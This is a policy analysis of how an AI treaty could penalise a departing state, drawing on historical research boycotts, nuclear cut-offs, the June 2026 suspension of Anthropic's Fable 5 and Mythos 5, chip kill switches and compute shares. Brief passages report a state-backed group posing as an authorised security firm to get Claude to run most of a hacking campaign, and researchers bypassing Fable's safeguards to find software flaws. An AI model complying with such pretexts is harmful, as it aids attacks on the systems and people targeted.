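To separate the loss of foreign research from the First World War's other effects, Iaria and colleagues worked out where each field in each country had got its frontier research before 1914. They defined the frontier as the most-cited 1% of papers. American biochemists had relied heavily on work from enemy countries, while American biologists had relied on work done at home. Since both groups lived through the same war in the same country, if the biochemists' output fell further, the most likely reason is the loss of German research.

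After 1914, American biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to biologists. Across all countries and fields, scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in American patents. Those who had depended on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half. This fits the suspicion that Russia's best-connected researchers suffered most after 2022.

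Iaria and colleagues checked several other explanations. Chemists had worked on weapons, but leaving them out did not change the result. Obituaries of more than 6,500 scientists showed no extra deaths among those who had relied on foreign research. The share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85%, while citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall disproportionately. A boycott of German work would presumably have covered the older papers too, so scientists probably hadn't seen the new ones.

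The 30% figure combines the war with the boycott, and access to journals was far worse during the war. It also leaves out any loss that the biologists shared. American biochemists belonged to the side that imposed the boycott, so excluding Germans hurt scientists on that side too.

Researchers could use the same method on Russia, comparing fields that relied on Western frontier research with fields that relied on Russian work. The effect would probably be smaller than in 1914, because Russian scientists can still read much foreign research within days of its release, and China never joined the boycott.

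### Whether isolation changed Russian policy

The 2022 cut-offs came with no offer of staged research access like the one the EU made to Switzerland. A defender of the sanctions could therefore argue that Russia's failure to make concessions doesn't prove it would have ignored such an offer. More than 9,000 Russian scientists signed an open letter against the war in February 2022, and they might have pressed for a deal. The sanctions could also serve a purpose without changing the government's mind, because a country with fewer physicists and less equipment may build fewer weapons.

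The evidence on the other side is that, by Orlova's account, the government then tightened its control of science and turned it further towards the war. It reserved free university places for engineering subjects that the arms industry needs and limited paid places in the humanities. A law of June 2025 requires approval from the FSB, the security service, before foreigners can take part in listed kinds of research. Russia has also banned at least 18 Western universities and academic programmes as "undesirable". FSB officers still press people who signed the letter to withdraw their names, and at least 40 scientists are in detention.

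Some physicists feared this outcome early on. In *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), Alexander Glazov, who works at the German laboratory DESY, argued that most Russian and Belarusian scientists opposed the war and that isolating them might push them towards supporting it. He added that European physicists would miss out on future experiments in Russia.

The second case is much stronger. As with CERN, the loss was too small to outweigh what the Russian government hoped to gain from the war, and it fell on people whom the government already distrusted. Russia has cut many of the remaining ties itself, so its security services may well see foreign collaboration as a danger, which could make *b* in the stay condition negative for them. The boycott of German science didn't end in a German concession either. The Allies softened first, and when they invited Germany to join the International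 Research Council in 1926, the German academies declined.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers, like particle physicists, depend on expensive machines, so a state that relied on a shared cluster would probably lose more by leaving than Russian mathematicians did by being cut off. The American biochemists' experience also suggests that a few of the best results are worth more than broad cooperation. An AI treaty might therefore give its members a stronger reason to stay by offering early access to one excellent laboratory's work than by sponsoring hundreds of ordinary joint projects.

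Open publication weakens the threat, because AI researchers put many of their papers and some of their models online, where a state outside the treaty can get them as easily as a member can. Leading companies keep their most valuable training methods and model weights to themselves. A state without access to those is worse off than a Harvard chemist in 1917, whose German journal eventually arrived. But most treaty members would lack access too, and governments can withhold from a departing state only what companies have agreed, or been forced, to share.

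Delay also matters more in AI. Finke puts the gap between American and Chinese models at seven months. A wait of 500 days is more than twice that, so even a temporary cut-off could leave a state that depends on others well behind.

Russia could turn to China, but the alternatives open to a state leaving an AI treaty would depend on who else had joined. If the United States and China were both members and enforced the cut-off, a smaller state would have no comparable alternative. If one of them stayed outside, it could offer the departing state models and computing power, probably on terms that suited itself. If one of them left, the remaining members could end up like the American biochemists, whose own boycott shut them off from much of the best work in their field.

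## Switching off access to pooled compute and hosted models

CERN took nearly 33 months to end its cooperation with Russian institutes. In June 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, withdrew its two most capable models from all customers worldwide within hours of receiving a government letter. Cutting off only one state is harder than cutting off everyone, especially if the machines are in that state.

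### Accounts, keys, networks, passes and buildings

| Method | Who must act | Likely time needed | How a departed state could get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | The cluster's operator or the model's provider | Minutes to hours | Use a shell company, or split its work among several providers |
| Revoking keys | The same | Minutes | Borrow a member's key |
| Blocking network traffic | The operator | Minutes to hours | Relay the traffic through a third country |
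| Cancelling staff passes | The laboratory, and the host's visa office | A day, or months if others must learn the work | Send people with a second passport or a new employer |
| Taking control of the building | The host's government | Hours | It can't, unless it is the host |

Closing accounts is the most familiar method. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI hardware by how close they are to practical use, and puts account closure in the most ready class because cloud companies already do it. But an operator can close only the accounts it knows belong to the departed state. A ministry could set up a company in a third country and order computing time through it, or buy a little from each of several providers so that none notices the total.

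It would help if providers checked new customers as banks do, asking who really owns the company, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Ansari thinks one provider could do this fairly easily, but coordinating the checks between providers is harder. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) describes a different use of a false identity that has already worked. A group probably backed by the Chinese state posed as a security firm running authorised tests and got Anthropic's Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign.

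A departed state might not need a disguise if commercial cloud companies were still willing to serve it. American rules restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but have not traditionally covered renting time on them. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that China could get round the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The bill he introduced that June would allow cloud companies to report suspicious customers but not require them to. Treaty members that closed a state's account on the shared cluster would also have to stop their own companies from selling it computing time.

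An access key is a secret code that a program sends with each request to identify the account making it. The operator can cancel a departed state's key in minutes, but a sympathetic university in a member state could forward that state's requests under its own key and send back the answers. The operator would see only an unusual rise in the university's usage.

Network blocks, in which the operator refuses connections from a country's internet addresses, are cruder. Anyone who can rent a computer abroad can get around the block by sending traffic through that computer. The block would also shut out members' own embassies and companies in that country.

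Chips are easier to locate than users. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The servers would help members discover whether chips sold to a friendly country had ended up in the country that left.

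Cancelling staff passes requires deciding who counts as belonging to the departed state. American export rules assign a foreigner to the country of his most recent citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. If a treaty copied this rule, an engineer from the departed state who later became a citizen of a member state would keep his pass, even if he still worked for his old government. CERN went by employer instead, and about 90 physicists kept working there by finding new employers.

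Employers can also find ways round a nationality rule. The Pentagon required people who handled its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (Dudley and Burke, 2025) describes how Microsoft still used engineers in China to maintain the Pentagon's cloud systems for nearly a decade, under an arrangement it called "digital escorts". Senior Pentagon officials said they hadn't known. If the American military could miss this on its own systems, a treaty organisation with a small inspectorate could easily miss it too.

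### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the United States, including access by its own foreign employees. The order did not affect the company's other models.

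The two sides disagree about whether this was necessary. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes an official who called the order a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, compared what the technique could produce to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic later tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could reproduce the one attack that Amazon's researchers had obtained from Fable. This is good evidence that Fable added little to this particular danger, although Anthropic ran the test and had the most to gain from the result.

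Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company shut out Americans as well. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it could obey only by suspending both models for everyone.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to it, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after going offline.

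The cut-off was therefore extremely fast but not selective. Fable's large user base explains much of this, since Anthropic describes it as a product for hundreds of millions of people, and few of them had given the company proof of nationality. But Mythos 5 also went down for everyone, although only a small number of known organisations had access to it. Those organisations presumably employ foreigners, so a list of approved customers wasn't enough to apply a rule about individuals.

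A treaty could avoid this by attaching accounts to states instead of people. If each member had a fixed share of a cluster's time, as EuroHPC's members do, and sponsored its own researchers, the operator could close one state's share without checking anyone's nationality. A few thousand sponsored researchers would be manageable. A hosted model open to everyone in the member states would have the same problem as Fable, unless the provider had collected proof of nationality in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they need such checks.

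The shutdown also took away less than it seemed to, because Anthropic's customers could switch to its older models or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same evening. Cody argues that the order did little for American security because similar abilities remained available elsewhere. Treaty members that wanted to hurt a departed state by closing one model to it would also have to close every comparable model, including those of competing companies.

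### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The letter was a private notice telling one company that it now needed a licence for a particular export. Officials had often used such notices to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two powers that Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, which nobody had used to exclude all foreigners before, allows a licence requirement where an export might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

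In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) separates three things the government might have meant to control: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can give, and any use of the model. Weights are the easiest to treat as an export, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only its foreign employees, some of whom might be best able to fix the fault.

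The order covered any use of the models, which put it on much weaker legal ground. The Commerce Department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export, and in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring remote access under export control, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which suggests the department did not already have that power. The bill was still pending in June.

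The government's best reply is that distillation can transfer some of a model's ability without anyone copying a file. In distillation, a rival company puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own on the answers, which Anthropic itself accuses Chinese laboratories of doing. Harvard Law Review draws a close parallel with ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet American rules don't treat showing the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Answers that would help someone build a cyber weapon might themselves count as controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers.

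Under the existing rules, the objections look stronger than the government's case, but Anthropic obeyed the same evening, so the dispute didn't delay the cut-off. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Treaty members should still settle the legal question in their own laws beforehand, because a company told to drop a large foreign customer might well go to court, and a judge could suspend the cut-off until the case ended.

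### How allied governments and politicians reacted

The United States gave its allies no notice. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, describes anger across nearly all of French politics, from Jordan Bardella on the right to Jean-Luc Mélenchon on the left, who called France a digital colony of the United States. Bruno Retailleau, a former interior minister, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. A spokesman for the European Commission saw the episode as further proof that Europe needed its own technology.

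Christakis thinks the critics were wrong to see the restriction as a weapon aimed at Europe. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. Export law gave officials the quickest way to force this, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. But Christakis accepts that the distinction made little sense as a security measure, since the restriction covered a French engineer protecting a hospital but not an American criminal.

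This seems right about the motive, but a government deciding whether to run its ministries on an American model will care less about why access was switched off than that one country could do it in an evening, on evidence nobody else had seen. No treaty was involved and no other state had a vote. If an AI treaty gave its members hosted access through American companies, the United States could cut off all the others, but they would have no authority to make those companies cut off the United States.

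Allies can protect themselves by building substitutes. The Commission had proposed a package for European chips, cloud services and AI earlier that month, and Canada had published a strategy with similar aims the week before, so the order strengthened existing plans. Each substitute shortens the replacement time, *T*, in the stay condition. A country that uses a cut-off carelessly therefore makes later cut-offs less effective, including any that a treaty might depend on.

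### When the departing state has the data centre

All the methods in the table except the last depend on the operator obeying the treaty organisation. If the host state leaves, its government can send police into the building and replace the managers, and the new managers can disconnect the other members. Those members could cancel the host's accounts only by sending instructions to machines that the host now controls. Legal ownership would help them very little, as was the case for Euratom with the plutonium at Sellafield.

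The ITER agreement forbids the host from leaving. A host willing to seize a data centre would presumably ignore such a clause, so the other members need something the host cannot control.

The safeguards that Forethought proposes against an American takeover are meant to provide this. The simplest is to spread out the data centres, with half of the project's computing power in the United States and half on the territory of other founders. If the eight other founders shared their half equally, each would host about 6% of the total, so none could seize much. But the draft treaty would also allow a single country to host that entire half.

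Spreading the machines out makes large training runs less efficient, because the chips constantly exchange data and work best close together. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (individual weights) across continents over ordinary internet connections, but frontier models are much larger. The project would therefore be tempted to do its biggest runs at one enormous site, and the American half would be the natural place for it.

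### Splitting the weights

If Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders proves technically feasible, unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. The United States would need five others to agree, and any four founders could block the unlocking.

Forethought doesn't specify a method, but the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a suitable one in 1979. For example, to let any two of three people recover a key, its issuer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the key's value, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two of them can then draw the line and read off the key. One person alone can't work it out, because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six people instead of two, the issuer replaces the line with a curve that takes six points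 to determine.

This protects weights in storage. But the chips need the weights in usable form to run the model, and a host that seized the building while the model was running might copy them from the machines' memory. Some chips can keep data encrypted even from their owner, but Ansari found that, as of April 2026, this didn't yet work across many AI chips at once, and training a frontier model takes thousands. The founders would therefore have to trust the host with any model they were using.

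They would also need to issue new parts whenever a founder left, and make sure the remaining states destroyed the old ones. Two-thirds of eight founders, rounded up, is still six, so blocking the use of a model would then take three founders instead of four.

### Shared kill switches

Forethought doesn't say how many founders must agree before they can use the kill switches they would share. If one is enough, New Zealand could stop an American takeover, but it could also halt the project over a trade dispute or while leaving the treaty. If all nine must agree, the United States could block any attempt to stop it. Requiring six would be a reasonable compromise, although the United States and three allies could then prevent the others from acting.

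The switch must also work when the people running the data centre oppose it. A host could cut the cable that carries an order to stop, so chips that need regular approval to keep running, like those Belfield describes, would be safer. In one proposal Ansari describes, each chip contains thousands of small security circuits. Each circuit counts down an allowance and, when it runs out, disables part of the chip until a new signed licence arrives. A gentler version would slow the chip to 1% of its normal performance.

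After a seizure, the host could use the machines only until their licences expired. If licences lasted a month, it would have up to a month to finish a training run and move the weights elsewhere. Daily licences would leave it at most a day, but a broken connection or a slow committee could then stop everybody's work.

### How ready the technology was in 2026

With the tools available in 2026, members could close accounts, restrict chip exports and send inspectors to data centres. Identity checks and software for locating chips needed some more engineering. Off-switches built into chips still needed research. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had begun in April 2026, it would have finished between late 2031 and early 2034.

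Joint control of training runs by several governments was further away. Ansari rates it as speculative, with no prototype and no agreed answer to what happens when one government fails to reply. The mathematics of splitting a key is decades old, so the difficulty is mostly in building the rest of the system and defending it against a state that physically holds the hardware. Ansari suggests aiming for machines that reveal tampering, an approach nuclear inspectors also take, because no chip is likely to withstand a determined government indefinitely. Such machines would alert the other members to a seizure but would not prevent it.

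Political resistance is also an obstacle. Ansari expected many states to reject chips that someone else could disable. Two months later, the Fable order gave them another reason to do so.

Until such chips exist, the best leverage against a host is probably its need for new hardware. Forethought notes that the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could refuse to supply the United States with chips or the machines that make them. It suggests this as a way to bring the United States into the project, but the four countries could also do it after a host seized shared chips. Like the penalty in Belfield's chip agreement, this would work slowly, because the host would keep the chips it had seized.

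## What cannot be taken back: knowledge, copied weights and people

A host that seizes a shared data centre keeps the chips, but a member that hosts no shared hardware also leaves with a good deal. Its researchers have learned methods in the joint laboratory, it may hold copies of model weights, and some of its engineers come home with years of experience. The remaining members can't threaten to withhold what a member already has, so each delivery lowers the recoverable share, *r*, in the stay condition.

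Deliveries can also make leaving more attractive. A state that doesn't know how to train a frontier model gains little by escaping a limit on training, because it couldn't exceed the limit anyway. After five years in a joint laboratory, it might be able to exceed it. That would increase its gain from leaving, *G*, and shorten its replacement time, *T*, even though the treaty's terms hadn't changed. Something similar happened twice with nuclear weapons, when the United States stopped cooperating with Britain and when the Soviet Union stopped helping China.

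### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in research on the atomic bomb. In 1941 a group of British scientists set out in detail how to make a uranium bomb, and the government showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. This lead disappeared quickly, as Brown describes in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. By 1942 the American effort had outgrown the British one, and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". The two countries pooled their efforts under the Quebec Agreement in August 1943.

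British scientists learned a great deal over the next two years. Some worked on bomb design at Los Alamos, some on enriching uranium in New York and Berkeley, and others on reactors at a joint laboratory in Montreal. Those who had worked in the United States wanted to build a plutonium bomb, but they knew too little about designing the reactors that make plutonium or about the chemistry of extracting it. The Montreal team had only begun to work on these problems.

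In 1944 Roosevelt promised Churchill that full collaboration would continue after the war until both sides agreed to end it. He told nobody in his government, and the promise had no force after his death. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited sharing nuclear information "even with close allies" (*What's the context*, UK government history blog, 2022). The act made passing on restricted data, civilian or military, punishable by death. British scientists still in the United States could no longer read papers they had written days earlier.

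The Act took effect on 1 January 1947. A week later, a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb without American help.

Britain could still bargain with the half of the Congo's uranium shipments it was receiving, which the American programme badly needed, and with its right under the Quebec Agreement to be asked for consent before the United States used an atomic bomb. In early 1948 it gave up the right of consent and some of the uranium in return for technical information, which the United States could stop supplying. According to Brown, the United States already had what it wanted from this deal when Britain pressed for full collaboration in 1949. The exchange ended in February 1950, after the exposure of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Britain's atomic research centre who had passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

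Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, nearly six years after the Act took effect. These dates give only a rough idea of how long the cut-off delayed Britain. The wartime project took about three years with enormous resources. Britain could hardly have gone much faster even with full American help, so the delay was probably no more than three years. Post-war poverty caused some of that delay. In early 1947 British factories were stopping work for lack of coal.

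Britain's wartime knowledge soon went out of date. A month after the British test, the United States tested a thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb. Britain had no successful thermonuclear test until November 1957. The United States restored full cooperation in 1958, after British scientists had shown that they could build such weapons and the Soviet Union's Sputnik satellites had alarmed Washington. Belfield points out that British nuclear submarines have since carried American missiles, first Polaris and now Trident. Supplying those missiles probably gives the United States more influence over Britain than the McMahon Act did.

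### China after the Soviet experts left

Shen and Xia (2012) argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev helped China with nuclear technology because he needed Mao Zedong's political support. The aid began in 1954 with peaceful research and extended to weapons in 1957, after Mao had backed Khrushchev against rivals in the Soviet party. In an agreement that October, the Soviet Union promised China sample missiles, uranium enrichment equipment, and a "teaching model" of an atomic bomb with blueprints.

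The Soviet Union gave China a great deal of nuclear help, including a research reactor and a cyclotron (a type of particle accelerator) that were ready in 1958. A former head of Beijing's Institute of Physics said it grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to 6,000 in two and a half years. Estimates of how many Soviet specialists worked on the programme range from 640 to more than 1,000. The physicist Wang Ganchang spent over three years at Dubna and became vice-director of the institute there, through which some Russian scientists can still work with CERN. China also benefited from training outside the Soviet Union. Qian Sanqiang, sometimes called the father of the Chinese bomb, had studied in Paris for more than a decade before he went home in 1948, according to the Nuclear Museum.

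The Soviet government held some things back from the start. Its bomb specialists could lecture only on the parts of a 1951 design they had worked on themselves, and it refused to share a more advanced device. It also held back the barrier used to enrich uranium by gaseous diffusion.

Relations worsened in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, a Taiwanese-held island, without consulting the Soviet Union. China then took months to hand over an unexploded American Sidewinder missile that the Soviets wanted to study, and it arrived without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev retaliated by withholding the teaching model, which, by one account, had been under guard in sealed railway wagons for about half a year. In a letter of June 1959, his government blamed test-ban talks with the West and suggested deciding what to do in two years. Khrushchev meant this as a warning and kept supplying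 naval and missile technology. But the quarrel grew, and by 23 August 1960 all the Soviet nuclear specialists had gone home with important blueprints, though some left documents with their Chinese colleagues.

The Soviet Union had promised to help China build 30 nuclear industrial projects. Nine were complete by September 1960, and another nine shut down for lack of equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over. Even so, China tested a nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, little more than four years after the last Soviet specialists left.

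Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably but came far too late to stop it. In 1957, Chinese planners hoped to have a small but complete nuclear industry before 1962, which suggests a delay of two or three years, though the plan may well have been unrealistic. After the Soviet letter, China's government allowed itself eight years to develop a bomb and took just over five. A blog article, *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*, reports Soviet claims that the aid had saved China at least 15 years, but disputes them because the Soviet Union failed to deliver some of what it had promised. Shen and Xia still think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid.

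The cut-off gained the Soviet Union very little. China named its bomb project "596" for June 1959, the month of the cut-off, and became more determined to build the bomb alone. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the programme and left his government without leverage. This seems right, although an earlier cut-off might have lost Khrushchev Mao's support when he needed it most.

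### What a state could take from an AI laboratory

Researchers can write down much of what they learn in a joint laboratory, and a state that leaves keeps their notes. The rest is tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, on the CIA's website, defines this in the nuclear case as what people learn from building and developing a bomb. In AI, it might be an intuition for why a training run across thousands of chips has started to go wrong.

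Few people seem to have this experience. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites a 2025 interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. If he was right, a joint laboratory that trained 15 more would have increased that number by about a tenth. But his figure was a guess, and the number has probably changed since.

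A state benefits from these people only if they come home and have something to work on. William Penney returned from Los Alamos in 1945 intending to resume his academic career, but the government recruited him and he went on to lead the design of Britain's bomb. Some Spanish physicists stayed abroad when Spain left CERN. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate that India loses most of the AI researchers it trains. A state with a well-funded AI programme is likely to get most of its engineers back, while a poorer state might lose them even if nobody cut off its access to shared compute and research.

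People can also take knowledge to a country that was never a member. Brown thinks Fuchs's spying explains much of how the Soviet Union was able to test its first bomb in 1949.

Copying weights is much easier than training a person. How long a copy remains valuable depends on how soon others can get an equally good model for free. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their models. Finke puts the lag between Chinese models in general and the frontier at about seven months. If the best open-weight Chinese models have the same lag, a frontier model that a state copies on the day it leaves will be no better than a free one about seven months later. The lag for open-weight models could be longer, because a company can publish its weights late or keep its best model private.

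The same lag limits how strongly the threat of losing hosted access can deter a state from leaving the treaty. A state that loses access to the best model can switch to a free one that is some months older, so it loses only the difference between the two. That difference could still be very large for a government defending its networks against a rival with the newest model.

A state with only hosted access to a model can still save the model's answers and later train its own model on them, a process called distillation. If its ministries and companies send a million questions a day, they collect 365 million answers in a year. The new model would probably be weaker than the original, especially on subjects nobody had asked about, but closing the state's account would not remove the stored answers. A provider might also find it harder to detect distillation by a member government than by an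 unknown user, because the government has good reasons for heavy use.

### How quickly a head start wears off

Suppose better methods keep replacing the ones a laboratory has taught its members, so that old methods lose half their value each year. The methods a state took with it when it left would keep about 71% of their value after six months, half after one year, a quarter after two years and only about 6% after four.

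In the starting case for the stay condition, membership was worth $10 billion a year. If all of this came from research methods, and new results kept the value steady for the states that stayed, a state that left would lose the following:

| Year after leaving | Average share of the value it still has | Loss that year | Same loss, discounted to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 72% | $2.8 billion | $2.8 billion |
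| Second | 36% | $6.4 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Third | 18% | $8.2 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Fourth | 9% | $9.1 billion | $6.6 billion |

The total loss is $21.8 billion, close to the $20.6 billion in the starting case, where the state lost a fixed 60% every year. But a state that could replace the laboratory in two years would lose $8.5 billion, compared with $11.4 billion at the fixed rate, because the methods it took with it would make up for much of the loss while it built its own laboratory.

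When a state leaves, the only research it loses is the results it would have received if it had stayed. If the laboratory closed on the day the state left, the remaining members would have the same ageing methods, and the state would have lost nothing by leaving. Past results, however valuable, therefore give a state no reason to stay. Members would do better to promise each other new results every few months than to give a new member everything they know on the day it joins.

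This is awkward for a treaty meant to slow AI down, because old methods stay useful for longer when progress is slow. If the methods took four years to lose half their value instead of one, the total loss in the example would fall from $21.8 billion to about $9 billion. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft treaty would restrict research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, and members could not publish or teach the banned parts. Members would therefore have very few new methods of this kind to withhold from a state that left.

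An old method can also remain dangerous after it has lost most of its commercial value. The bomb design that Soviet specialists explained in China in 1958 was seven years old, but it was still a design for an atomic bomb. Similarly, a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus could still do so after a better model came out. A state that left the treaty might therefore still be a threat to the other members even if it was no longer much of a competitor.

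### What it costs to give members less

Members could host their models centrally instead of handing out copies. This would make the benefit easy to withdraw, but it would also disadvantage every member, including those that never meant to leave. They could not adapt the weights, they would have to send sensitive questions to machines they didn't control, and they could lose access in an evening, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. If the provider also limited the number of questions to prevent distillation, a ministry that legitimately needed many answers would have to wait. Encrypted copies would avoid some of these problems once the technology works on large clusters.

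Restricting what scientists can tell each other also has drawbacks. A 1957 report to the Soviet party leadership described advisers in China who had not been told what they could disclose. They feared punishment, so they said little or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. A joint laboratory that showed each visiting scientist only a small part of a training run would keep more of its secrets but probably do worse research.

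Nuclear suppliers sometimes have a right to demand their goods back. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires this right in most civil nuclear cooperation agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. If the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its international safeguards agreement, the United States can require it to return the equipment and materials it received, along with any plutonium it has made with them.

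An AI treaty could give members a similar right over chips they had supplied and any models trained on those chips. The right would work much less well for the models, because a state could hand over one copy of a model's weights and keep another, which it could not do with plutonium.

Even with chips, the supplier might recover little by using this right. If chips last about four years and a dispute over their return takes two, the supplier gets them back with half their working life gone. The remaining members would also need to record who owns every advanced chip and where it is. Belfield suggested in 2024 that such a register could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC. That would be a fairly small burden, although banks might charge more to finance a data centre if another government could demand its chips back.

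Removing or disabling all of a departing state's large clusters, as the MIRI treaties require, would put a much heavier burden on the other members. Officials can remove chips only if they know where they are, so Article V of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would require every member to keep its large clusters in declared sites, update its register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A member might have to move its chips into fewer buildings to make them easier to inspect.

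Belfield describes a less drastic option, which is to limit how fast chips can exchange data with each other. A state that left with such chips could still run models on them, but could not easily link them into a cluster large enough for frontier training. Members that stayed would face the same limit at home, so they would depend more on the shared cluster. They would then lose more by leaving, but governments that already worried about depending on the cluster would be less willing to join.

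Members have no acceptable way to take back what people know. Article IX of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft would allow officials to interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and track their jobs and whereabouts. This might reveal that a state was assembling a team, but it would not stop the team from working. Good engineers might also avoid the joint laboratory if working there led to years of surveillance. The laboratory could offer its best staff permanent posts so that fewer went home, but the other members would have to pay their salaries, and poorer members would lose the people they had hoped to gain by joining. A government that sent ten engineers and got two back might reasonably decide that it was paying to train a workforce for others.

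## How large the benefits must be to hold a leading AI state

A leading state has an AI industry at or near the frontier, so losing a few engineers or some time on a shared cluster would hurt it much less than a country with few engineers and little compute of its own. Abecassis and colleagues put about 75% of the world's AI compute under American control in 2025, 15% under Chinese control and 5% in the EU. The American and Chinese figures match a May 2025 count of known computer clusters by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI has since traced AI chips through customs records, and its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

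### What the whole pool would add

The most generous treaty imaginable would pool all the AI compute in the world and let one member have sole use of it. If that member were the United States, its share would rise from 75% to 100%, or 1.33 times what it has now. In the same position, China would have 6.7 times its current compute, and the EU 20 times.

| | Share in 2025 | Gain from sole use of the pool | Latest share | Gain from sole use of the pool | Time to grow that much alone |
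|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 1.33 times | 72% | 1.39 times | 4 months |
| China | 15% | 6.7 times | 10% | 10 times | 2.5 years |
| EU | 5% | 20 times | 5% (2025 figure) | 20 times | 3.3 years |

The last column assumes that each country's computing capacity multiplies by 2.5 every year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new computing capacity added worldwide has grown at about that rate since 2024. At that pace, the United States would need about four months to add as much compute as all other countries combined have now. China would probably need longer than 2.5 years because it can't freely buy the best chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

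The pool is therefore worth least to the United States, whose exit would matter most. Better data are unlikely to change this. A Federal Reserve (2026) analysis treats figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds, but even if China's share were 20%, the pool would multiply China's capacity by five. The American share also seems to be rising. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that the United States took 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15%, Europe 5% and other countries outside the United States 11%. That would leave the United States with 69%, and the pool would multiply its capacity by only 1.45.

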